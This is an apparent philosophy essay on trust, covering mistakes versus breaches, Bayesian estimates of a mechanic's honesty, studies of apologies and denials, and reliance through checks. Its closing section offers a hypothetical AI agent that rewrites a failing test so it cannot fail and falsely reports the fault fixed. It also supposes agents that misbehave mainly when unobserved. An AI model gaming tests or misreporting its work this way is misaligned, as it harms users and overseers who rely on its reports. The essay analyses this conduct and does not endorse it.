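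The estimates are rough, partly because the survey identified only each person's county. Bottan and Perez-Truglia say they can rule out a fall in belief as large as the fall in attendance. Their claim is fairly convincing for belief in an afterlife, where the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 10. For belief in God, the interval runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 14, so a fall as large as the one in attendance is barely compatible with the data. Smaller falls in either belief are quite possible.

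People's behavior in the first few years makes it more plausible that they kept their faith. The share calling themselves Catholic fell by 14 points, but the share belonging to another religion or denomination rose by about 10, and attendance at services didn't fall. Many who left the Catholic Church apparently tried another church before giving up on churches altogether. They seem to have stopped relying on the Catholic Church while still believing much of what it had taught them.

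The outward half of the one-way claim may still hold, even though a very serious breach left a central belief more or less intact. Most adults who believe in God presumably don't do so on the word of an accused priest. They may have learned the belief from their parents or found their own reasons for it, and Bottan and Perez-Truglia think such beliefs are too deeply ingrained to change much in adulthood. A belief first taken on trust can gain other support, and it may then survive when the believer learns that the original speaker was a bad man.

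A better test would be whether parishioners still believed things they could know only from the clergy, such as a bishop's announcement that his diocese had passed every allegation to the police. The survey included no question of this kind, but people who had stopped going to Mass because of a scandal would probably have been slow to believe the bishop.

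## Whether failures and errors damage trust in motives

A mechanic tells a driver that her brakes need replacing, and the next day a second garage tells her they are fine. The mechanic may have lied to get the work, or he may have misread a gauge. If he lied, she has reason to doubt him about much else. The other half of the one-way claim applies if he only made a mistake. It holds that people who see a failure or a false statement as innocent generally go on trusting the other person's motives, and that they are usually right to.

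### Excuses

The case for this starts from how people ordinarily excuse one another. Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 essay on blame and responsibility, gives the example of someone who treads on another person's hand. It may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help or out of contempt, but the injured person will generally feel a resentment in the second case that he wouldn't feel in the first. He resents the other person's attitude towards him, which the pain alone doesn't reveal.

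In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, her book on Strawson's essay, Hieronymi quotes Justice Holmes's remark that even a dog "distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". She suspects the dog may only be working out whether to fight or run, whereas people care about how the other person regards them.

An excuse separates what someone did from why he did it. According to *Freedom and resentment II* (2017), a course handout on Strawson, a person who pleads ignorance or clumsiness claims that his action misrepresented his attitude. Anyone who went on resenting him would be misjudging his character. If the mechanic explains that a stone behind the disc made the same noise as a worn pad, he admits he was wrong but denies trying to cheat anyone. If the driver accepts this, she has some reason to doubt his skill at diagnosing noises, but not his motives.

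But liars make excuses too. A mechanic who had invented a fault would also say "I misread the gauge." An excuse protects trust only if the hearer believes it, and that depends partly on what she already thinks of the speaker. A driver will probably accept her mechanic's explanation if she trusts him, but not if she has caught him cheating before.

This may explain much of the asymmetry in the one-way claim. People can still accept an excuse after an honest failure, but they find that harder after a breach, so they may mistake the next honest error for another breach.

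### How trust filters evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that trust tends to give people "blinkered vision", an idea it credits to the philosophers Judith Baker and Karen Jones. Someone who trusts her brother not to harm anyone will resist evidence that he has harmed someone.

Distrust, by contrast, tends to make people suspicious of even good behaviour, as the philosopher Trudy Govier observed in a passage D’Cruz cites. Victoria McGeer thinks that trust and distrust "inhabit incommensurable worlds", because each leads people to interpret events in ways that reinforce it. If the mechanic takes £20 off the bill, a customer who trusts him might see a kindness, while one who distrusts him might wonder what he has added elsewhere.

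Trust often survives an error, as we would expect if trust makes people read errors charitably. This doesn't show that it should survive, because someone who would forgive any mistake would go on trusting a swindler as easily as an honest person.

### When charity becomes blindness

Hieronymi's view of trust helps distinguish reasonable charity from blind trust. She thinks full trust is a belief that the other person will do what they are trusted to do, and that people can believe something only for reasons they take to bear on whether it is true.

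In one of her examples, a woman and a man agree to meet for dinner to plan an event. The woman then hears that all his friends are going out that evening to celebrate a promotion. She doubts that he will come, but she goes to the restaurant anyway, and he turns up. When she tells him about her doubts, he is more bothered that she doubted him than impressed that she went. Similarly, a driver who gives her mechanic the benefit of the doubt after a wrong diagnosis doesn't fully trust him, even if she behaves exactly as before.

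Hieronymi tentatively suggests that trust could be a kind of default, rather than something that should waver with every piece of evidence. Someone who intends to go to a lecture doesn't first collect evidence that she keeps to her plans; she only needs to have no reason to doubt it. Perhaps people can also think others are trustworthy as long as they have no reason to doubt it. If so, the driver doesn't have to investigate every error. But if an error does give her a reason to doubt the mechanic, she shouldn't ignore it just because thinking badly of him would be unpleasant.

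Other philosophers think it can be rational to trust a brother because a loving relationship depends on it. McGeer argues that hopeful trust can be rational even when it goes beyond the evidence, because it can encourage people to live up to it. These are good reasons to treat a brother as honest and not to accuse him on thin evidence, but they have no bearing on whether he has already done something wrong.

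Baier proposed that trust is unsound if it would collapse once the truster learned what the other person was relying on to keep it going. The driver's trust fails this test if the mechanic is counting on her never to ask for a second opinion. But people often can't find out what the other person is relying on without first ceasing to trust.

### What a mistake reveals about motives

The model that showed how much the driver should believe her mechanic can also show what a false statement reveals about his motives. As before, *s* is the probability that he is honest, *a* is an honest mechanic's accuracy, and dishonest mechanics always say "replace". If he says "replace" and her brakes turn out to be fine, the probability that he is dishonest becomes

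(1 − *s*) / [(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *a*)].

Before the mistake, the driver thinks *s* is 0.98 and *a* is 0.95. One false "replace" should raise her probability that he is dishonest from 0.02 to 0.29.

Suppose 10,000 drivers have good brakes. Dishonest mechanics serve 200 of them and tell all 200 to replace their brakes. Honest mechanics serve the other 9,800 and mistakenly tell 490 of them the same thing. Of the 690 drivers wrongly told to replace their brakes, 200, or 29%, have a dishonest mechanic.

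After one false "replace", the driver should be much more suspicious, but an honest mistake is still more likely than dishonesty. A second false "replace", independent of the first, would raise the probability that the mechanic is dishonest to 0.89, and it would no longer be reasonable to assume that he means well. If one faulty gauge could have caused both errors, the second is much weaker evidence of dishonesty.

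A mechanic who wrongly says "no work needed" has made a dangerous mistake and lost a sale. The mistake lowers the probability that he is dishonest to zero, because dishonest mechanics in the model never turn down work.

The effect of a false "replace" also depends on how much the driver trusted the mechanic beforehand and how skilled she thinks he is.

| What the driver thinks of him at first | Accuracy if honest | Chance he is dishonest | After one false "replace" | After two |
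|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly knows him | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Trusts him | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Has trusted him for twenty years | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Trusts him, but thinks him less skilled | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

So trust should influence, to some extent, how people interpret evidence. A customer of twenty years can reasonably excuse a mistake that would make a newcomer leave. But after two mistakes, she should be about as suspicious as the driver with less experience of him was after one.

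An error damages trust in a mechanic's motives more if he is skilled. Clumsy mechanics make many honest mistakes, so one more is little evidence about their motives. When an expert gets an easy diagnosis wrong in his own favour, it is harder to believe that the mistake was honest.

Forgiving each mistake can also keep the driver from noticing that the mechanic is dishonest. Suppose she forgives the first mistake, because it was probably honest, and goes back to being 98% sure of him. After the next mistake her suspicion will rise to 0.29 again, and she can forgive that one for the same reason. She could go on like this for years, with an excuse that sounds sensible each time. To avoid this, she has to take the mistakes she has forgiven into account when she judges the next one. She can disregard a mistake entirely only if she has independent evidence that it was innocent, for instance if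 the second garage tests his gauge and finds that it reads wrong.

She could also look at which way his mistakes go. If half the brakes he sees are good, an honest mechanic who is equally accurate with good and bad brakes should condemn good brakes about as often as he passes bad ones. If he makes five independent mistakes, the chance that all five bring him extra work is 1 in 32, however skilled he is. One customer will rarely catch five mistakes, but an inspector might.

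A pattern of profitable mistakes can mislead a customer about a mechanic's motives. A conscientious mechanic may replace brake pads that still have some wear left because he would rather waste a customer's money than risk her life. Nearly all his mistakes would be profitable, though he didn't make them for profit. Another mechanic might judge more brake pads to be worn when business is slow. He isn't lying, but his interests have affected his judgement, and a customer who noticed the pattern would be right to trust him less.

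### Carelessness

A mechanic who wrongly says the brakes need no work probably isn't greedy, but he may not have checked them. Suppose one mechanic in twenty doesn't bother to check and is wrong half the time, while the others are wrong 5% of the time. A single mistake in either direction then raises the probability that the mechanic didn't check from 5% to 34%.

Failing to check is partly a matter of motive. Someone who steps on a hand in the dark has a better excuse than someone who does it while reading his phone on a crowded beach, though neither meant harm. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when people could easily have found out, because it suggests they didn't much care what happened. So when a mechanic wrongly says that no work is needed, his error can count in favour of his honesty but against his concern for his customers.

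Even the earlier result about dishonesty is less clear-cut if dishonest mechanics are also careless. Suppose they tell one customer in five that no work is needed, without checking. A false "no work needed" then raises the probability that the driver's mechanic is dishonest from 0.02 to 0.08. A false "replace" raises it to 0.25, so the mistake that favours the mechanic is still stronger evidence of dishonesty.

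D'Cruz describes how doubts about someone's skill can grow into doubts about his motives. A homeowner who turns down a man's offer to rewire her house may suspect that he doesn't know his own limits. If so, she can't count on him to tell her which other jobs he can do. If he seems to invite trust recklessly, she has reason to doubt him more widely. She should doubt him more widely still if his recklessness comes from indifference to her and not just from bravado.

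Jones uses the term "rich trustworthiness" for being trustworthy and also letting others know what they can rely on you for. A mechanic who says he doesn't work on electric cars has this quality, at least about electric cars. He is no better at fixing them than a mechanic who accepts the job and botches it, but the customer has much more reason to trust him about everything else.

How people feel after a failure may indicate whether they think it revealed incompetence or ill will. D'Cruz expects doubts about competence to produce wariness or vexation, and suspicions of ill will to produce resentment. A driver who is merely exasperated with her mechanic presumably still thinks he means well. But people who have lost money and are running late may not be very good at telling exasperation from resentment.

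### What people infer about character and skill

Psychologists have studied more directly whether people think less of someone's abilities after learning that he has behaved badly. In *Unethical and Inept*, Stellar and Willer (2018) first asked 98 adults whether shoplifting, neglecting an elderly parent or cheating on a spouse would reveal anything about how well a man did his job. Of these adults, 82% said the behavior was irrelevant in every case they considered.

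But people did use moral information when they judged the competence of particular men. In one experiment, 490 students read about men who had done something immoral outside work, something admirable, or something more related to ability. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the job performance of the immoral men at 4.57 and that of men who had failed to learn a new skill, such as swimming, at 6.29. So a moral failing lowered the men's apparent competence more than a failure of ability did. Stellar and Willer acknowledge that the moral failings were also worse things to learn about someone, which probably explains some of the difference.

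The effect also appeared when people thought they were judging real strangers. In another experiment, participants watched a man play the Trust Game and either split the money or keep all of it. On a 10-point scale, they rated his competence at 8.16 if he had split it and 5.23 if he had kept it.

Stellar and Willer think people see immoral behaviour as a sign of low social intelligence, meaning poor understanding of other people and of social rules. In their last experiment, participants rated an immoral man's competence at 5.56 and a moral man's at 6.44. When participants also learned that the man was highly socially intelligent, the ratings were 6.28 and 6.58, which weren't significantly different. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the gap wasn't significantly smaller than it was without the extra information.

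These experiments support the outward half of the one-way claim, since people will be slower to rely on someone who seems less competent. But Stellar and Willer didn't test whether incompetence makes people seem less moral. The closest evidence is Graczyk's experiment, in which intelligence-test results seemed to have little effect on how moral people judged imagined strangers to be. This weakly supports the reverse half. But doing badly on an intelligence test doesn't let anyone down, unlike botching a brake repair.

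Failures of skill also seem to matter less than moral failures to people's overall opinion of someone. Lee (2021) describes an experiment in which participants read two descriptions of a person's behaviour and rated their impression after each. Descriptions about morality changed their impressions more than equally positive or negative descriptions about competence or sociability.

### How quickly impressions change

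In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (2018), Siegel, Mathys and colleagues studied how firmly people hold their views of someone's character. Participants learned about two people who could earn money by giving painful electric shocks to a third person. One would give shocks for less money than the other. According to Scientific American, the two were fictional. Participants predicted each decision before seeing it, and after every three decisions they rated the person from "nasty" to "nice" and said how confident they were.

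Participants rated the person who gave shocks for less money as nastier, but they were less sure of this rating and changed their predictions about him more quickly. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains the model that Siegel and colleagues used. In simplified form, it is

new belief = old belief + (uncertainty × surprise).

Surprise here is the difference between what someone expected and what they saw. The same surprising act changes a confident person's view less than an unsure person's. In laboratory studies, the model accounted for 87% of the variation in people's predictions.

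This suggests that trust could resist evidence without any loyalty or wishful thinking. People may be surer of their good impressions than of their bad ones, and so change the good ones more slowly. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* found the same pattern among imprisoned men. But *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* found a much smaller difference in certainty among 20 people with the disorder than among 106 without it.

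Siegel and colleagues note that because people sometimes make mistakes, suspicion can lead someone to think badly of a good person and damage a relationship. Molly Crockett, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a well-designed brain "would not write someone off completely at the first sign of trouble".

The results seem to conflict with Govier's and McGeer's view that distrust perpetuates itself. If bad impressions are less certain than good ones, they should be easier to change. But participants in the experiments could see exactly how many shocks someone gave and for how much money. A driver who distrusts her mechanic has to guess the reason for a £20 discount, and if she stops going to the garage, she gets no new evidence. Bad impressions may be easy to correct with clear evidence but hard to correct with the ambiguous evidence people usually have.

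*A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reports that, in one experiment, people who had seen bad behaviour changed their minds faster in later, unrelated judgements of competence. After a breach of trust, people may therefore take a mechanic's ordinary mistakes as stronger evidence that he is bad at his job.

### What surveys of trust measure

People often tell surveys that they have less "trust" in an institution after it has done badly, but they may mean only that they have less confidence in its ability. Such answers don't necessarily show that failures damage trust in motives.

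*Exploring the measurement of political trust* (Rydén, de Fine Licht and colleagues, 2024) examined the answers of 1,760 people in Sweden about six public agencies, including the police and the Public Health Agency. Respondents said how much they trusted the way each agency carried out its work, and whether the agency had the competence, motivation and opportunity to do it.

People gave higher trust ratings to agencies they thought were more competent than the others. The estimated effect of perceived competence was 0.61, while the corresponding effect of motivation was between 0.1 and 0.2. For the Gender Equality Agency, the effect of motivation was indistinguishable from zero. These estimates are on the statistical model's scale, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

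This fits a wider disagreement between fields. Zheng (2023), in *When does competence matter*, notes that trust researchers have regarded competence as the main source of trust, whereas social psychologists generally find that character matters more. The two groups may be measuring different things. In Devine and colleagues' experiment, where imaginary governments openly served either themselves or their citizens, motives mattered somewhat more than competence in most of the countries.

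The Swedish result doesn't show that people care little about motives. The trust question asked about the way agencies "carry out their work", which prompts people to think about competence. The motivation question didn't really measure whether people felt secure about an agency's motives, because an agency can be highly motivated for bad reasons. People who on average thought agencies competent also tended to think them motivated. Rydén and colleagues had to combine the two averages, so part of the effect can't be assigned to either competence or motivation alone.

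Still, a fall in a standard trust rating after a failure is weak evidence that people have begun to doubt anyone's motives. If the driver gave her garage four stars last year and two this year, she might think the mechanic has become dishonest, or only slow. To find out which, researchers would have to ask her about his honesty and his skill separately, and preferably also whether she still used the garage.

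### A narrower claim

The one-way claim is too strong if it means that failures and errors don't damage trust in motives. It is more defensible to say that a failure gives people reason to doubt someone's motives only to the extent that a person with worse motives would have been more likely to fail in that way.

If a repair is late because a supplier sent the wrong part, the driver has no reason to doubt the mechanic's motives, since they didn't cause the delay. If he wrongly tells her that a part needs replacing, she has some reason to doubt them, because greedy mechanics say this more often than honest ones. If he wrongly tells her that no work is needed, she has little reason to suspect greed but some reason to suspect that he didn't look. In each case, how much she should change her mind depends on what she already knows about him.

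On this version, a breach and a failure differ partly in degree. Proof that the mechanic invented a fault is strong evidence about his motives, while a failure can be strong evidence, weak evidence or none. Becker can still be right that failures that seem innocent leave people feeling secure, but a trusting person might want to see more failures as innocent than they should.

Whether people respond this way is less certain. They seem to infer incompetence from bad character more readily than the reverse. But none of these experiments compared an honest mistake with a self-serving one that did the same damage, and then measured belief, reliance and trust in motives separately. The evidence for the psychological claim is therefore still mostly everyday experience of excuses and judgements about strangers.

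## Restoring trust in motives, and relying on people without it

A driver who has caught her mechanic inventing a fault may look for reasons to trust his motives again. Or she may stop trying to trust them and keep using him anyway, with enough checks that he has little chance to cheat her. Many people do some of both, but the two aims can conflict, because the more closely she watches him, the less she learns about how he behaves when nobody is watching.

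### Evidence that someone has changed

If the mechanic knew that a second garage would inspect each job, ten honest jobs in a row are weak evidence that his motives have improved. He may only be afraid of getting caught, like the mechanic who feared the council's inspectors.

To put rough numbers on this, say the driver thinks there is a 20% chance that he has reformed, meaning that he would now be honest even if he could safely cheat. If a reformed mechanic would do something with probability *h*, and an unreformed one would do it with probability *k*, then once he has done it, the probability that he has reformed is

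0.2*h* / (0.2*h* + 0.8*k*).

The values of *h* and *k* below are invented, but their order seems realistic.

| What the mechanic does | *h* | *k* | Chance that he has reformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Refunds the charge she caught | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Does ten honest jobs that he knows she will have inspected | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Does one honest job that he thinks nobody will check | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
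| Confesses to an overcharge that nobody had noticed | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

If a man confesses to a customer that he overcharged her, his confession is strong evidence that he has reformed, because an unreformed man would rarely make it. But this holds only if confessing costs him more than he can expect to gain. If he returns £80 that he overcharged her two years ago, and her future business is worth £1,500 to him, a clever swindler might do the same. The confession would be more convincing if she had already moved to another city, because he could no longer expect her business.

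How the mechanic behaves when he thinks no one is watching is useful evidence to the customer only if she finds out about it. She could ask a friend to bring in a car whose brakes she knows are good. This works until the mechanic suspects that any customer might be testing him. He will then be careful with all of them, and his honesty will again be weak evidence of anything except caution.

Accepting a penalty can also be good evidence of his motives. If he reports himself to his trade association, knowing that it may suspend him, he probably cares about more than his income. Signing an agreement to pay £5,000 for any *future* false diagnosis is some evidence of his intentions, because a man who planned to cheat would be reluctant to sign. But the agreement also gives him a selfish reason to be honest, so his later honesty is weaker evidence of a conscience than it would have been without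 it.

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, draw on earlier research to argue that people tend to treat one dishonest act as good evidence of dishonesty but discount one honest act, since dishonest people also behave well when it pays or when someone is watching. People judge skill the other way round, giving more weight to one success than to one failure, since a batter who hits a home run has shown that he can, even if he strikes out the next time. If this is right, trust in someone's motives should be harder to regain than confidence in their skill.

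### Apologies and denials

Kim and colleagues tested whether an apology or a denial does more to repair trust. In their first experiment, 200 students played a manager who was hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter said the candidate's last employer had reported that she filed a tax return understating a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it deliberately. The candidate then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

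Apologising generally worked better than denial when the accountant was accused of ignorance, and denial worked better when she was accused of fraud. Students who saw her deny the fraud had more faith in her integrity and were more willing to hire her than students who saw her apologise for it. Kim and colleagues explain that an apology both admits guilt and signals an intention to do better. People readily believe that an ignorant accountant can learn the rules, but a promise to reform can't easily undo the damage of admitting fraud.

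In a second experiment, 444 students also learned that the state accountancy board had found the candidate guilty or innocent. The same pattern held. Overall, a candidate whom the board found guilty did better if she had apologised. But a candidate guilty of deliberate fraud did almost as well on most measures if she had lied about it. Kim and colleagues call this irrational, but the students may already have thought so badly of her that the lie made little difference.

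Later studies support parts of this. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, showed 204 Swiss employees a similar interview, in which the candidate had sent a sensitive email to her whole department. Those who saw her apologise for this failure of competence rated her trustworthiness at 5.34 out of 7, compared with 4.58 among those who saw her deny it. Both groups then learned that she had helped keep a local volleyball club going. This improved their ratings by similar amounts, so her ratings stayed higher among those who had seen her apologise.

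Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, tested responses to a breach of integrity. They gave 282 students in Sweden news reports about a fictional energy company suspected of bribing foreign officials. When the evidence was weak, students rated the company's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 if it denied the bribery and 2.44 if it apologised. When the reports described hidden-camera footage of an official taking the money, the rating was still higher after a denial (3.16) than after an apology (2.43). The students thought this evidence was fairly strong but not conclusive, so many may have believed the denial.

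The results don't all agree. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, found that an apology was more credible than an excuse or a refusal, which helped repair trust. But the apology also harmed trust, presumably because it accepted responsibility.

A successful denial mostly persuades people that there was no breach. That helps an innocent person or a convincing liar, but not someone who admits what he did and wants people to trust him again. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, even the better response only partly restored trust. Ratings after it were higher than those a separate group gave just after hearing the accusation, but generally lower than those that group gave before hearing it.

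That separate group of 71 students also provides evidence about whether failures damage trust in motives, since the tax return was equally wrong in both versions of the story. Accusing the candidate of fraud lowered their ratings of both her integrity and her competence, but so did accusing her of ignorance. Kim and colleagues suggest that viewers may have wondered whether worse was to come, because the video stopped right after the accusation. An accountant who files returns she doesn't understand may also seem not to care much about her clients. Still, the result counts against the idea that people keep doubts about skill separate from doubts about character.

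### Recovery after deception

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied whether good conduct can repair trust, and whether lies make this harder. They had 262 people play seven rounds of the Trust Game with what the participants thought was a single partner. In each round, participants could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, which tripled it. The researchers had fixed the partner's choices in advance, so that the partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even when they had kept their money.

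Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a message from their partner promising to return $12. So everyone saw the same selfish behaviour, but only half also received lies.

Participants who hadn't been lied to soon began to pass their money again once the partner behaved well. This fits the finding by Siegel and colleagues that people can revise a bad impression quickly when the evidence is clear. Participants who had been lied to recovered much less. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that, among participants who got no further messages, the lies reduced the chance of passing in the sixth round by 36 percentage points. They conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception, but that conclusion relies on projecting the trend beyond the rounds played.

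The lies also worked at first, so the people who received them passed their money more often in the second round and lost it more often. These extra losses might explain part of the difference. But the lies also made the partner's intent to exploit them clearer, which should matter if people were judging motives and not just counting losses.

Before the third round, some participants received a promise, an apology or both. A promise to return $9 in every round raised the chance of passing by 58 percentage points among people who hadn't been lied to, but by only about 7 points among those who had. By the sixth round, good conduct had made the promise unnecessary for people who hadn't been lied to, and they passed about as often without it as with it.

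An apology that expressed regret but offered no explanation or repayment made no clear difference on its own. Schweitzer and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan in which apologies and offers of penance did help restore cooperation. Perhaps an apology needs to involve a sacrifice, as the mechanic's confession does.

Participants passed their money significantly less often in the seventh round, which they knew was the last, even though the partner had returned $9 four times in a row. The partner had nothing more to gain from their cooperation, so some of the recovered "trust" was probably reliance on the partner's interest in keeping the game going.

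### Trusting someone in the hope that he will improve

If good conduct under inspection is weak evidence, the driver might try leaving the mechanic alone with her car and hoping he behaves well. This would be therapeutic trust, like lending a car to an unreliable teenager. *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust* (Cohen 2023) describes McGeer's view that depending on someone in this way can develop his ability to recognise that others are vulnerable to him and to act accordingly. The truster doesn't need evidence that he is already trustworthy.

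Philip Pettit proposed a less demanding mechanism, which relies on most people's desire for others' esteem. A driver who openly counts on her mechanic shows him, and anyone watching, that she has a good opinion of him. He will lose that good opinion if he cheats her, so he has a reason to be honest even if vanity is his only motive.

This mechanism is probably weaker after a breach. The mechanic knows the driver has caught him cheating, so he may doubt that the driver still has a good opinion of him to lose, although he might hope to win it back. Like fear of inspectors, a wish to look good can make him more reliable without making him care about the driver. It might still lead to something better, since people who behave well to look good sometimes get into the habit.

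Hieronymi objects that therapeutic trust falls short of full trust, which requires belief, but it can still lead to full trust. A driver who stops checking gives the mechanic a chance to be honest when he could cheat. If she later learns that he was honest, she has a kind of evidence she couldn't have got from inspections.

How much she risks matters. On the earlier figures, an inspected job is worth £50 to her if she thinks there is an 80% chance of a good repair. Without the inspection, hopeful trust would have to raise that chance to 95% for the job to be worth as much. She would be more sensible to start by letting him replace her wiper blades unsupervised and to keep inspecting the brakes.

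### Relying on people without trusting them

The driver can get her car fixed without changing her mechanic's motives. She can have his work inspected, or pay him a flat fee for a diagnosis so that he earns nothing extra by finding a fault. She can also split his power over her by having one garage diagnose the problem and another repair it. The first garage then has little reason to invent faults, unless the second pays it to.

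Divided power works only if the people who share it are independent. Suppose each of two inspectors misses one false diagnosis in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one false diagnosis in a hundred will get past both, but if the second inspector copies the first one's report, one in ten still will.

Liberal political thinkers make a similar case about governments. Hardin wrote that "the beginning of political and economic liberalism is distrust". As D'Cruz explains the argument, if officials tend to arrange benefits for themselves, people whose interests they might sacrifice have good reason to distrust them. Thinkers such as John Locke, David Hume and James Madison therefore looked for ways to organise government that would make abuse less likely, whoever was in office.

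Hardin went further and argued that most citizens of a large modern society can't trust their government at all, because trusting officials requires knowing their interests, and few citizens know them. Faulkner replies that trust can also be an expectation about what officials ought to do, together with a presumption that they will do it, and that a citizen can have this without calculating anyone's interests. Faulkner seems right about ordinary trust, but the case for checks doesn't depend on whether he is. A citizen who presumes that officials are honest may be wrong about some of them, and those officials may do a lot of harm before she finds out.

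Checks don't have to express distrust. If the council inspects every garage in town, no mechanic has much reason to feel insulted, because the rule implies that some mechanics might cheat without singling any of them out. A driver who has only one mechanic's work inspected, because she doesn't like the look of him, is making a more personal judgement.

### Distrust as a defence against injustice

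Distrust of particular people can be valuable too. The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy defends it by drawing on Martin Luther King's view of white moderates. D'Cruz reports that, on her reading, King thought the moderates had the right reasons for supporting racial justice but were kept passive by fear and inertia. He was confident that they wouldn't act justly on their own, and Krishnamurthy argues that this distrust helped protect people against white tyranny.

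On this reading, King's distrust was mainly about what the moderates would do, since he granted that they had good reasons for acting. His case shows how reliance can fail even when trust in someone's values survives, because sympathy without action is of little help to people waiting for their rights.

D'Cruz doubts that distrust always involves expecting a particular failure. A patient may distrust a doctor because drug companies have been paying for the doctor's holidays, without predicting which prescription the doctor will get wrong. Another philosopher, Erich Matthes, thinks distrust is partly something people do, by refusing to rely on others, rather than only a belief. In his view, citizens who keep a healthy distrust of their representatives are taking part in democracy, whether or not they prevent tyranny.

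But people also distrust those who have done nothing wrong. Cohen describes an example that D'Cruz takes from Barack Obama's memoir. When Obama was a young man, an older woman in his grandparents' building became agitated because he got into the lift behind her. She told the manager that he was following her and refused to apologise even after learning that he lived there.

D'Cruz argues for humble trust, an attitude in which people are sceptical of their own feelings of trust and distrust, especially when they are reacting to someone who seems different from them. Someone who distrusts others without good reason treats them as dishonest, threatening or incompetent, and can exclude them from opportunities they deserve. The experiments on apologies suggest that misplaced distrust could arise easily, since an unproven accusation was enough to make students think less of a job candidate.

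Krishnamurthy's and D'Cruz's advice may conflict less than it seems to, because their cases differ. King was responding to what the moderates had failed to do, while the woman seems to have reacted to little more than Obama's appearance. The possible harm from a mistake also differs. King might have offended some moderates by underestimating them, but a man can lose a home or a job if a landlord or an employer shares the woman's suspicions. So it seems reasonable for people with power over others to be slower to act on distrust, and to prefer checks that apply to everyone.

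### What checks cannot replace

Checks are least useful when it is hard to say in advance what a good job involves. An inspector can measure the driver's brake pads, but he probably won't ask whether the mechanic noticed and mentioned a fraying seat belt. Nobody thinks to put such things in a contract, so they depend on whether the mechanic cares.

Somebody also has to rely on the inspectors. The driver could pay a third garage to check the second, but she would have the same problem with the third. The threat of exposure and independent checkers with different interests can make cheating very difficult, but at some point she has to accept somebody's word.

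Checks can also prevent trust from developing. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan in which binding contracts had this effect. People whose partners cooperated under a contract credited the contract, not the partner. Faulkner mentions O'Neill's similar argument that institutions meant to make organisations more transparent often undermine the trust they were supposed to restore. So a driver who wants to trust her mechanic again will have to relax the inspections at some point, perhaps by having only a few jobs inspected at random.

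Cohen thinks trust also expresses a kind of respect. When we rely on someone's commitment, we treat him as a person who can keep it because he made it. If the driver merely calculates that the mechanic won't risk a fine, she isn't relying on his conscience. Cohen allows that people who prove untrustworthy may lose their claim to this respect, so the mechanic has little reason to complain. But his apprentice, who has never cheated anyone, might reasonably mind if the driver has all of his work inspected too.

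## Responding to misbehaviour in AI agents

Suppose a small hotel uses an AI agent to maintain its booking software. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in many steps, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. The owner asks it to fix a fault that sometimes books two guests into the same room. One of the software's automatic tests fails because of this fault. The agent reports that the fault is gone and every test passes. But it has rewritten the failing test so that it can't fail, and the software still sometimes double-books rooms.

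If an employee had done this, the owner would doubt the rest of his work, because he apparently cared more about appearing to have finished than about the guests. She can reason the same way about the agent only if it has something like a motive.

### Whether people can trust AI or only rely on it

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people shouldn't regard AI as trustworthy. Some theories of trust require the trusted party to have emotions, and others require that people can hold it responsible for what it does. Ryan thinks AI meets neither condition. It does meet the conditions of "rational" theories, which treat trust as a kind of prediction, but Ryan classes that as reliance. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about systems that help doctors make decisions.

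Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy machines diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use them. The worry is fair, because if the hotel owner complains that the agent betrayed her, she may forget to ask why a company sold her software that rewrites tests. But blaming the company won't help her decide which of the agent's other jobs to recheck.

Other theories allow trust in things that have no motives. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes one kind of trust as no longer asking whether something will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope stops worrying about it, and someone who trusts an online calendar follows it without checking. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) describes a stance that comes before justified belief, which people can take towards objects and their own senses as well as one another.

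Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude fits the agent's owner well, since she read that every test had passed and went to bed. It is less helpful the next morning, when she finds that the agent rewrote the tests. A climber who finds a frayed rope will start questioning ropes again, but she has no reason to think this one frays only where she isn't looking. An agent that rewrites tests might misbehave mainly where its owner isn't looking.

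### Dispositions in place of motives

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. Some dispositions are directed at a result. Suppose the hotel's agent repairs easy faults, rewrites the tests for hard ones, and deletes any test it can't rewrite. Its methods vary, but the tests stop failing each time. If the owner describes it as disposed to make tests pass rather than to make the software work, she can predict what it will do about the next hard fault.

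Knowing a disposition like this can serve much the same purpose as knowing a motive. The driver wanted to know whether her mechanic would stay honest if the council stopped its inspections, which is a question about what he is disposed to do. Two mechanics could feel differently about their customers and still behave the same way without inspections. So the hotel owner can ask what result the agent reliably pursues, and whether it would sacrifice her interests to get it, without deciding whether the agent feels anything.

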